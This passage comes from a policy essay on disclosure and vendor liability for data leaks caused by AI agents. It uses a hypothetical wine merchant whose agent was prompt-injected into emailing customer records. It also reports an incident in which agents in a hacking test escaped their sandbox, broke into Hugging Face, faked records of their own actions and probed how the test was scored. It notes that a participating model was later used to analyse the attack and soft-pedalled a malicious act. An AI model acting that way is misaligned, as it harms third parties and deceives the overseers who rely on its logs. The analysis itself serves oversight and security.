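- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it results in death or injury
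- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A leak of 12,000 customer records is far below this threshold. Legislators wrote both laws mainly for disasters, so personal data leaks still fall under general breach laws, which require little information about how an agent failed.

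### What disclosure is for

Arguments for wider disclosure tend to run together four purposes, and each calls for different information.

People who know their data have leaked can protect themselves. A customer who learns that a scammer has her order history can ignore the scam, and one whose licence number leaked can freeze her credit file, which prevents most lenders from opening accounts in her name. Both need to know quickly, whether a clerk or an agent sent the file. If a filter stopped the look-up before any data got out, the customer has nothing to act on. Helping people protect themselves is therefore a good reason to tell them when their data may have leaked, but a weak reason to tell them about near misses.

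Disclosure can also shame companies into spending more on security. Washington's attorney general publishes the notices companies submit, "for public education purposes", on a page called *Data Breach Notifications*. But a merchant's notice would name the merchant, so a vendor whose agent leaked data at 500 shops might appear in none of the 500 notices. The publicity would then miss the company that could change the product, unless vendors also had to disclose. Studies disagree about how strongly companies respond to such publicity.

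Regulators need to know how many leaks occur and what causes them so they can decide where to investigate and whether the law needs changing. They have little of this information for AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that the public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on media reports and lack specialist investigators like aviation's. These databases are therefore unlikely to include a leak that no journalist hears about. Washington's annual report already sorts breaches by type of attack, so the state could add a category for AI agents without creating a new duty to notify anyone.

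Other deployers need technical detail, such as what the planted message looked like, which tool the agent used and which setting would have stopped it. Breach notices contain almost none of this. The case for sharing these details is especially strong for AI agents because many run on the same few models, so a message that works on one merchant's agent may work on thousands. SAFE's draft describes publishing tests, detection rules and model configurations for deployers to apply directly.

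Using disclosure to shame companies conflicts with using it to teach others. A company that expects bad publicity will report as little as the law allows, while one that can report in confidence avoids the publicity. Aviation deals with this by keeping individual reports confidential and publishing the lessons in a bulletin that any pilot can read. Accascina wants the same default for SAFE, because if the lessons stay inside the membership, non-members will repeat mistakes that members already understand. This arrangement seems right for near misses but would be a poor one for actual leaks, because the people affected have a claim to know who lost their data.

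### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is notice fatigue. Cascade PBS reported that Washington residents received 11.6 million breach notices in the year covered by the 2024 report, more than one for every person in the state. People who get several a year may stop reading them, and a duty to notify whenever an agent opens the wrong record would add notices that recipients don't need to act on.

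This objection is a serious problem for Washington's proposal, which would send notices directly to residents. It has much less force against near-miss reporting, where analysts read the reports as part of their job. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring organisations to notify residents only when they can't rule out that the data reached an outsider, and to report all other incidents to the attorney general.

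Disclosure could also help attackers. A description of a flaw can show them how to exploit it, and because vendors can't fully fix prompt injection, attackers may adapt a message that worked on one product for use on another after the first vendor has closed its gap. Security researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. A disclosure duty could follow the same sequence, and vendors could publish the signs of an attack without a working message. Some risk would remain, but criminals already share methods, as they did with the trick against Meta's support assistant, so secrecy would mostly keep deployers uninformed.

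Companies also complain about duplicate reports. The merchant may already owe reports to a European authority and several American attorneys general, and SAFE or an AI incident law would add another form with its own deadline. The EU is moving towards fewer reports. The answer is to add a few questions to existing forms, such as whether an AI agent was involved, which product it was and what instruction it followed. Near-miss reports would still need a new channel, but companies would file them instead of breach reports.

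A special rule for one technology is also odd. Under Washington's proposal, a company might have to notify residents if an AI agent viewed their records without authority, but not if a human intruder viewed them and took nothing. The customers' interests are the same in both cases. Supporters can answer that one flaw in an agent can affect thousands of businesses, but this is also true of ordinary software. In 2023 criminals used a single flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

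Legislators could answer most of this objection by writing the rules more broadly. Washington could define a breach as unauthorised access by any kind of intruder, as Florida does, and a duty to disclose flaws could cover all business software that handles personal data. The broader reform would face more opponents, which may be why the attorney general's office proposed the narrower version.

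## The case for making vendors responsible

Wider disclosure would help the wine merchant learn about flaws sooner, but the merchant would still pay for most leaks. Other reformers want to move responsibility to the companies that sell the agents. Some want courts to make vendors pay after a leak, and others want regulators to set security requirements that products must meet before they go on sale. Both groups point out that the vendor sets an agent's default behavior, and that a wine shop is unlikely to change much of it.

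### An older argument about software

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, has argued since the early 2000s that software is insecure largely because the companies that write it don't pay for the damage. Buyers can compare features and prices but can rarely judge security, so a vendor that delays a product to make it safer may lose sales to one that doesn't. The merchant saw its support agent answer questions well in a demonstration, but couldn't tell from it that the agent would also email the customer database to a stranger. The contract capped what the vendor would owe if that happened.

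The Biden administration adopted much of this view in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. In a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, it promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop vendors with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract and set higher standards of care for software in some high-risk settings. The administration also said it would develop a safe harbour for companies that built their products securely. Congress never passed such a law. Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, conceded a month after Donald Trump returned to office that one would normally assume the idea was dead.

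*Incentives for Improving Software Security* (Lipner, 2024) calls tort liability the wrong approach but agrees that the strategy was right to shift the burden away from end users, who are poorly placed to carry it.

### What a safer default would be

Reformers often say that vendors should ship agents with "safer defaults". For an agent that handles personal data, four settings would matter most.

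| Default | Effect in the wine merchant's case | Cost to the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| No outbound message without approval | A clerk would see a draft addressed to a stranger with 12,000 records in it | Someone has to read the drafts |
| Read-only access | The agent could look up an order but not change an account or delete a record | Customers wait for a person to make changes |
| Approved recipients only | The mail system would refuse the attacker's address | New enquirers wait for a person to reply |
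| Logs switched on | The merchant could establish what left, when, and which email prompted it | Storage, and another store of personal data to protect |

Read-only access would not have stopped this leak by itself, because the thief only needed the agent to read records and send them. It would have helped in the Meta case, where the assistant linked new email addresses to other people's accounts. A list of approved recipients would need to cover web addresses as well as email addresses, since EchoLeak got data out through a web request that required no user action.

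Ordinary software can enforce these limits when the agent tries to use a tool. The model may still follow the thief's instruction, but the mail system only compares the address with a list, so clever wording in an email can't change the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "action control" for limits on what an agent may do, as distinct from limits on which data it may see.

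If approval were on by default, the merchant could still turn it off to get faster replies, but that would be a deliberate choice that a court could examine. The argument that deployers should answer for their choices is much stronger when the product is safe by default. At present, GDPR's rule on protective defaults binds the merchant but not the vendor.

### Three designs for liability

Few reformers want vendors to pay for every leak. According to DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), which surveys 123 articles, liability often requires both that the vendor failed to meet some standard of good practice and that the insecurity actually showed itself. The proposals differ mainly in how they set the standard.

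Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, law professors at Fordham University, want to base software liability on product liability law, with strict liability for defective design. They argue that this would do more than negligence law to encourage better security, according to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023). A court would examine the product instead of the vendor's conduct, and decide whether the vendor could and should have chosen a different design, given the risks it could have known about. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees similar promise in the approach for AI.

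Under this approach, the merchant's customers could argue that a list of approved recipients would have been a better design. The vendor could not win merely by showing that its engineers worked hard or that its competitors shipped the same open settings, which would matter a great deal if open settings are normal in the industry. The drawback is the cost of litigation. *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024) points out that courts may have to work out, years later, which alternative designs were available and what they would have cost.

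Ordinary negligence law would require a vendor to act as a reasonably careful developer would. This standard adapts easily to different products, but vendors can't predict how a jury will apply it, so some will spend too much on security and others will risk spending too little. Several reformers would therefore add a minimum standard, a list of practices that always count as negligence.

Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, bases this minimum standard on known weaknesses in the product itself. In the later article he applies the idea to government purchasing, arguing that a vendor should be liable if its software contains a common weakness that an available technique would have eliminated. His examples include the flaw that lets attackers run database commands by typing them into a web form. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2023), in *Shields Up For Software*, call their version a "sword"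 and give the example of an administrator account with a built-in password that nobody can change.

Such a list could include an agent that can, by default, read strangers' messages, search a whole customer database and email any address, with no check in between. Vendors would object that some customers want an agent like that, which is a reason to apply the rule only to default settings and let customers change them. Prompt injection itself could not go on the list, because no technique eliminates it.

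For flaws above the floor, Dempsey would have courts analyse whether the product was defective, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, and would protect vendors with good development practices from liability for flaws that are hard to detect. Lipner would rather make vendors be open about their development process than expose them to lawsuits. Dempsey answers that a good process doesn't guarantee a safe product, and that the federal government accepted vague promises such as "a good-faith effort" in its form for software suppliers.

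A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it met a stated standard. Bambauer and Teplinsky pair their sword with a "shield" that applies issue by issue. A vendor that shipped the merchant's agent able to message only approved recipients might be immune from claims about messages to strangers, but not from a claim that its own staff had mishandled the logs. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would revise both lists every year and could add newly discovered dangerous practices in an emergency. At first, vendors could either certify themselves or pay for an outside inspection.

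Others would tie the protection to existing schemes. Tschider proposes a safe harbour based on government-approved private certification. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes giving immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Ohio has protected businesses from some data breach claims since 2018 if their security follows recognised frameworks, mainly those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Choi, in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, doubts that NIST's guidance offers the quick fix that many people hope for. A safe harbour needs a test that a vendor can clearly pass or fail, which is hard to base on guidance that lets each company decide what suits it.

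### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed bill in the US Congress is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. Hawley's office argues in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that this would encourage companies to design systems safely instead of rushing them to market.

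A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. It would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care. To prove that a design was defective, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The four defaults above are the obvious candidates for that alternative.

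The bill would remove one of the largest obstacles for the merchant's American customers because it counts "financial or reputational injury" and some emotional distress as harm. Ordinary product liability law, including the EU's new directive, does not cover most of these harms. Customers would still need standing to sue in federal court.

The merchant would also be much better protected. A court would have to dismiss the merchant from the case on request if the vendor was a party, was within the court's reach and could pay, unless the merchant had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. If the vendor was insolvent or out of reach, the merchant could be liable in its place. Even after a dismissal, customers could bring separate claims against the merchant under other laws, such as California's rules on reasonable security.

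A merchant that turned off a safe default would probably keep its protection. The bill treats a change as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it, and a vendor that provided the option to turn off the default plainly anticipated its use. The vendor could still argue that the agent was not defective when sold and that the merchant's choice caused the leak.

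The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could invalidate the usual cap of one year's fees. But only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue under it. A merchant that is a company seems to have no claim under the bill for its own costs, such as legal fees and breach notices, and could recover from the vendor only if a court held the merchant liable for the vendor's failure.

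Vendors would have particular reason to resist the start date. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, the law would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier.

The bill has made little progress. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk, but on 3 August Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

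### Other American proposals

The Hugging Face break-in increased support in Congress for liability, mostly where agents attack other companies. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, senators of both parties argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). This bill would probably not help the merchant's customers, because the merchant's agent did not hack anyone.

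A House proposal may come closer. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm. The merchant's customers are third parties because they have no contract with the vendor. The draft may help them, depending on whether it counts lost privacy or money as harm.

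Other proposals would set standards without necessarily giving customers a legal claim. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST publish standards and best practices for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Courts might later use those standards to judge whether a vendor took reasonable care. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports talks on making technology companies responsible for safe design. The draft contains a duty of care and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would place a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on deployers as well as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes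 to AI Liability* (2026).

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead give some developers immunity if they met safe harbour conditions. It covers tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, so it would not protect the wine merchant's vendor. Steptoe listed this bill, too, as having only been introduced.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois and New York that would apply product liability to AI, and proposals in other states that would protect companies that follow NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

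The Trump administration has mostly resisted new liability. In June 2025 the president removed the part of a Biden order that would have required federal software suppliers to submit evidence of secure development, but left much of the order in force. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. A vendor would surely argue that this covers a thief's planted email. That June the president ordered voluntary federal reviews of powerful new models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

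### Security rules before sale in the EU

The EU has already passed a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, that will require manufacturers to sell hardware and software with a secure default configuration from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer and a business customer will be able to agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Products will also have to expose as few openings to attackers as possible, handle only the data they need, and be able to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, though users will be able to opt out of the recording.

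These requirements closely match the four defaults, but the Act does not mention AI agents or say which settings are secure. Each manufacturer first assesses the risks of its own product. A regulator could reasonably argue that an email assistant is not secure by default if it sends messages to any address without approval, but no authority has yet had to decide this. Manufacturers that break the main requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

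Under a separate cybersecurity rule in Article 15 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which describes a planted instruction well. High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically and allow human oversight.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

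| Agent product | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's support agent, run entirely in the vendor's cloud | Probably not | No |
| Assistant built into an installed office program | Probably yes | Only if the vendor intends it for a high-risk use |
| Cloud agent that screens job applicants | Probably not | Yes |
| Installed program that screens job applicants | Probably yes | Yes |

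A product that both laws cover can generally satisfy the cybersecurity rule in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. Neither law is likely to cover the wine merchant's agent, though it reads strangers' email and holds thousands of people's records. Coverage under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on how the vendor delivers the software, and under the AI Act on what the customer uses it for, but neither determines whether an agent can leak data. Reformers who want rules that apply before sale could close much of this gap by extending the secure default requirement to agents that run only in the cloud.

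### Courts or regulators

Supporters of liability doubt that officials can write good rules early enough. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, and its main requirements will take effect more than three years later, in a market where agents change within months. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticize the AI Act, arguing that it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and its makers and users have clearly separate roles. A court can judge the particular agent that caused the leak, whatever category it belongs to. Bambauer and Teplinsky add that lawsuits force vendors to reveal how they design and test software, information that is otherwise hard to get.

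People who prefer advance rules answer that a lawsuit needs a victim who knows what happened and has lost enough to make suing worthwhile. The merchant's customers may never learn that an agent sent their records, and each might expect only about €100 in compensation. A regulator can examine a product before anyone has lost anything. A vendor also sells the same agent everywhere, so it can't easily design for courts that disagree about one setting.

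Rules set in advance are not always more certain, however. "Secure by default" is about as open to argument as "reasonable care" until standards bodies fill in the detail, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's large role in writing AI standards could weaken them. A court system with a published list of worst practices could give vendors clearer answers than a rule that vague.

The harder disagreement is over whether a vendor that follows the rules should still be open to lawsuits. Under the AI LEAD Act, breaking a safety regulation would make a product defective, while a court could consider compliance but would not have to accept it as a defence. Supporters of a safe harbour think vendors have little reason to pay for audits if a jury can disregard them. Opponents worry that vendors will do only what the list requires. If attackers found a way around approved recipients, a protected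 vendor would have less reason to act until CISA changed the list. Bambauer and Teplinsky accept that vendors could do no more than the minimum, and they would make the requirements demanding enough that meeting them would still provide good security.

They also warn that large companies may lobby for expensive requirements that do little for security but keep smaller competitors out. A five-person vendor might not be able to afford the certificate under one system or survive a lawsuit under the other.

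Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, argues that reformers have concentrated on when a vendor should be liable and neglected what happens once it is. Damages could far exceed the vendor's income. If one flaw in a vendor's agent leaked the records of 12,000 people at each of 500 shops, those six million people could claim $600 million at $100 each. If each shop paid $40,000 a year, the vendor would receive $20 million a year.

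Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest capping damages for small companies, except for software used mainly in critical infrastructure. They argue that the threat of bankruptcy is enough to make a company take security seriously, even if it doesn't face the whole cost of a breach. That may be right about the vendor's incentives, but a $20 million cap would leave each of the six million people with about $3.

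## Whether a leak can be noticed and traced to its cause

Disclosure duties and liability both depend on somebody noticing the leak and showing what caused it. The wine merchant found out only because a customer complained about an odd scam email. If she had deleted it, or if the thief had quietly sold the records, the merchant might still not know.

### Why these leaks are hard to see

Security software mostly looks for unusual activity, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or an unauthorized program. A manipulated agent may produce neither, because it reads the database through the account the merchant gave it and sends the records through the merchant's own mail system. The AEPD points out that some agents work with an employee's credentials or control the cursor on the employee's screen. The logs may then make it look as if the employee took the records.

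Each step also looks like normal work, because a support agent opens strangers' emails, looks up customers and sends replies all day. KC and colleagues describe privacy harms that arise from chains of lawful data uses, where a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single step and no company holds all the pieces. The same problem makes a leak hard to notice. An email containing 12,000 records would stand out to anyone who checked the size of outgoing messages, but a thief could have the agent send one customer's details at a time, and each message would look like a reply about an order.

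Repeating the attack may not reproduce the leak either. According to the AEPD, a variation as small as a delayed reply from another service can change what an agent does. The instructions that Alizadeh and colleagues planted worked about one time in five. At that rate, an engineer who sent the thief's email to the merchant's agent again would see no leak four times out of five. Ten attempts would all fail about 11% of the time, and twenty about 1%. A useful test therefore needs many runs, preferably on the same version of the model, which the vendor may have replaced by then.

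The AEPD attributes this unpredictability to builders failing to keep control of the information sources, software versions and memory that an agent uses, and does not think it is inevitable.

### Which records would settle the matter

Copies of the thief's email and the outgoing message do not prove that one led to the other, because the agent might have made a mistake or an employee might have asked for the export. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), an article on the AEPD's guidance, makes the general point that someone has to know what the agent did between input and output, as well as the input and output themselves.

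| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | The planted instruction and when it arrived | Merchant |
| Run record: the text the model received and each tool it called | Whether the agent read the instruction before it looked up the customers | Vendor |
| Database log | Which records the agent retrieved | Merchant, or the company that hosts its database |
| Outgoing mail log | What left by email, when and to which address | Merchant |
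| Log of web requests | Whether data left by another route, as in EchoLeak | Vendor |
| Model version and settings | Whether anyone can repeat the test | Vendor and model provider |

The run record is the most important evidence of what caused a leak. If it shows that the agent read a stranger's email, searched for every customer and then wrote to an address given in that email, with no employee involved, few people would doubt the cause. The cause is harder to trace when an agent keeps notes between tasks, because it may have read the instruction days before acting on it.

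### What agent products record by default

AI products differ widely in what they log, and vendors often change the settings. In 2025, Microsoft's audit log was on by default for most business customers. It recorded who had used Copilot, when, and which files or emails Copilot had drawn on, and it normally kept these records for 180 days. Microsoft stored the wording of questions and answers separately. Salesforce could record the prompts and responses behind its AI features, but only if an administrator turned this on. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents recorded model outputs and tool calls by default, except for customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from retaining their data.

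An audit log can miss events even when it is switched on. In July 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman found that if he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log might not list the file. Microsoft fixed this in August but did not plan to tell customers. A company that searched its log for signs of a leak before the fix could have wrongly concluded that Copilot never opened the file.

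Privacy law also gives companies reasons to log less. A full run record of the merchant's leak would contain all 12,000 customer records, creating a second copy that someone could steal. Under the Spanish guidance, organisations should limit logs, pseudonymise them and set retention periods, according to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*. To keep leaks traceable while storing less personal data, the vendor could log the agent's search request, the number of records returned and the recipient's address, but not the records themselves. It would still need to keep the text of incoming messages for a while, since the planted instruction would be there.

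### The first notification in Spain

On 14 September 2026 the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) announced its first notification of a personal data breach that an AI agent had reportedly carried out. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent searched generic files for vulnerabilities and logged in. It then looked for flaws in the application on its own and found one that let it change personal data and open invoices.

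Francisco Pérez Bes, the agency's deputy director, warns in the post that this account comes from the breached organisation and that the agency still has to analyse it. He describes the language model only as well known, and adds that its use does not mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider's systems. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency also wants organisations to review their response times, because procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow.

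The caveat matters because a victim can log the requests that reach its system but usually can't see the software that sent them. The speed and pattern of the requests may suggest that an agent sent them, without proving it.

Regulators rarely have the capacity to fill such gaps. apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025* states that the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) referred only 11 of that year's cases for investigation, or about one in 250. The workload has grown since, and the AEPD (2026) counted 4,494 notifications in the twelve months to June. In most cases, the regulator will probably only ever have the notifying organisation's account of the cause.

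### What investigators could reconstruct at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in left far more evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents weren't supposed to have open internet access, but they reached the internet through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

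Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, work that usually takes days. In its notice of 16 July, the company could describe the attacker's route but could not identify the model used in the attack, and it was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data.

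OpenAI had the missing records but did not connect them to the attack. A security alert on 27 June had led its staff to agents that were using the package server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and OpenAI's server name appeared in its investigation (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The agents' transcripts described the attack at length, but apparently nobody had read them in time.

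OpenAI then gave access to two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on a dump of 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The transcripts include the reasoning each model wrote out before it acted.

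From the transcripts, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could tell which agent had posted the first working credentials and which had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board, measured by who had written the messages. They also concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

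Other things remained uncertain:

- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere.
- **False entries.** About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run instead. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
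- **Times.** The transcripts had no timestamps for single actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
- **The model.** OpenAI had locked away the model behind about 95% of the agents, so nobody could test how it would have behaved under other conditions.
- **The analysis.** There was too much text for three people to read, and they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It once summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious.

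METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover the extent of the security compromise, which matters most to people whose data might have leaked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

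### What carries over to a manipulated agent

In both cases an outsider's agent broke in, whereas the merchant's own agent gave the records away, which makes the merchant's leak harder to notice. Hugging Face's attackers ran code on its servers, took over accounts and moved between systems, all of which can set off alarms. The merchant's agent did only what it had permission to do, so the fact that Hugging Face detected its attack is weak evidence that the merchant could have noticed the leak.

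Tracing the leak should be easier, however. Hugging Face had to infer what the attacking agents were doing because OpenAI held their transcripts. The merchant's agent ran on its own vendor's software, so if the vendor kept a run record, the merchant should be able to get it. There would also be far less evidence to analyse. METR used about $400,000 of computing credit to analyse an attack by hundreds of agents, while the merchant's leak may involve one agent handling one email.

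Tampering is also less of a concern with a support agent that can only search a database and send email, because it normally can't reach the vendor's logs. OpenAI's agents could fake their records because they had taken control of part of the system that ran their commands. If the support agent can also delete email, though, a thief could use a planted message to get it to erase both the instruction and the sent copy. The merchant would then need a log that the agent cannot change.

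### What the wine merchant could prove by Saturday

The merchant has 72 hours to report the leak to the data protection authority, counted from Wednesday, when an employee found the outgoing message. That message shows the time it was sent, the recipient's address and the 12,000 records, which is most of what the first report must include. The merchant can also search for other messages to the same address.

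Finding the cause will take longer. The merchant can read the emails that arrived shortly before the leak, but an attacker may have hidden the instruction in text a reader wouldn't see. Even if an employee finds it, the merchant can only show that the instruction was there and that the leak followed.

The merchant also can't show that nothing else leaked, because an outgoing mail log would not record data that left through a web request. Dubach makes the same point about Hugging Face in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, noting that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left. Hugging Face first reported what it had found and what it was still checking, then published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. The merchant could do the same, since GDPR allows reporting in stages.

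For the rest, the merchant needs the vendor to supply:

- the run record for the leak, and for any other run that handled email from the same sender
- a list of the web requests the agent made or caused
- the model version, instructions and settings in use at the time
- any warnings from the vendor's filters
- whether the same message reached other customers' agents

On Wednesday, the merchant should ask the vendor for the run record and ask it to suspend any automatic deletion. GDPR requires a processor to help the controller meet its breach duties, taking into account the information the processor has, but it does not require any particular log. If the vendor never made a run record, neither the merchant nor a court can obtain one.

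The customer who complained also has to show that the scammer learned about her order from this leak and not from her own inbox. If a hundred customers received scams that quoted orders from the leaked file, a hacked inbox would be a very unlikely explanation. Some companies add invented customers to their databases, with email addresses they use nowhere else, so that a message to one of those addresses suggests someone has stolen a copy.

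Missing logs would mostly hurt the merchant in a European court and the customer in an American one, because the burden of proof differs. American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but that rule does little to help a customer whose merchant never turned logging on.

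## Whether disclosure laws reduce breaches and harm

A company can report only the leaks it notices, but disclosure laws could still do a lot of good if notices led people to protect themselves or pushed companies to improve their security. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where every state adopted a breach notification law between 2003 and 2018. These laws probably reduced identity theft a little in their early years. Studies of their effect on the number of breaches contradict each other, and hardly anyone has directly measured how much effort companies put into security.

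### Comparing states with and without a law

Identity theft reports rose in most of the years when states were adopting these laws, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the laws look harmful. Researchers therefore also compare states that adopted a law with states that had not yet done so. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates the method with Colorado, which adopted a law, and New Mexico, which had none. Between 2006 and 2007, reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 residents in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If reports in Colorado would otherwise have risen as much as in New Mexico, the law prevented about 8 reports per 100,000 residents.

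The full studies make this comparison for all the states over many years. They adjust for lasting differences between states, such as California's size, and for nationwide changes in a given year.

Comparing states can understate what a disclosure law achieved, and this weakness is hard to remove. A national retailer that tightens its security because of California's law also protects customers in New Mexico, so the two states look more alike than they would if only California had benefited.

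The data on identity theft are also imperfect. They come from complaints to the FTC, and many victims never complain. A new law might raise the number of complaints by making more people aware that they are victims.

### Identity theft

The best-known estimate, from Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), is that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average between 2002 and 2009. Their 2008 draft, which used fewer years of data, found a fall of only about 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. A later draft by Romanosky and colleagues, using data up to 2009, estimated a 5.7% fall, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%.

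That draft analyzes all fifty states in half-year periods and adjusts for income, unemployment, population, other fraud and laws that let people freeze their credit files. The researchers found no pattern of states with more identity theft adopting disclosure laws sooner, which could have distorted the result. The result held when they used newspaper coverage of identity theft to adjust for rising public awareness.

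The result was weaker when the researchers measured reports per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes. The fall was then about 4% and only marginally significant. States with stricter laws did no better than the rest.

It is also unclear what the 6.1% refers to. The 2011 abstract describes it as a fall in the identity theft that data breaches cause, but the draft's calculation uses all reported identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. According to the abstract, corporate breaches cause up to 35% of identity theft. If the laws affected only that share, they would have had to reduce it by about 17% to lower the total by 6.1%, which is a large effect for laws that work mainly through notification letters.

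Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used the same FTC source for 2005 to 2019. They also found less identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period. They concluded that the laws had done little to reduce the misuse of data in the long term.

Their year-by-year estimates are less certain than that conclusion suggests. In one version of the analysis, identity theft reports were about 9% lower a year after a law took effect and 22% lower after four years. Estimates for later years are no smaller, but they are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By the end of 2009 only five states still had no law, which left few for comparison. The benefit may have faded, or it may have lasted but become too hard to detect.

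### Which parts of the laws seem to matter

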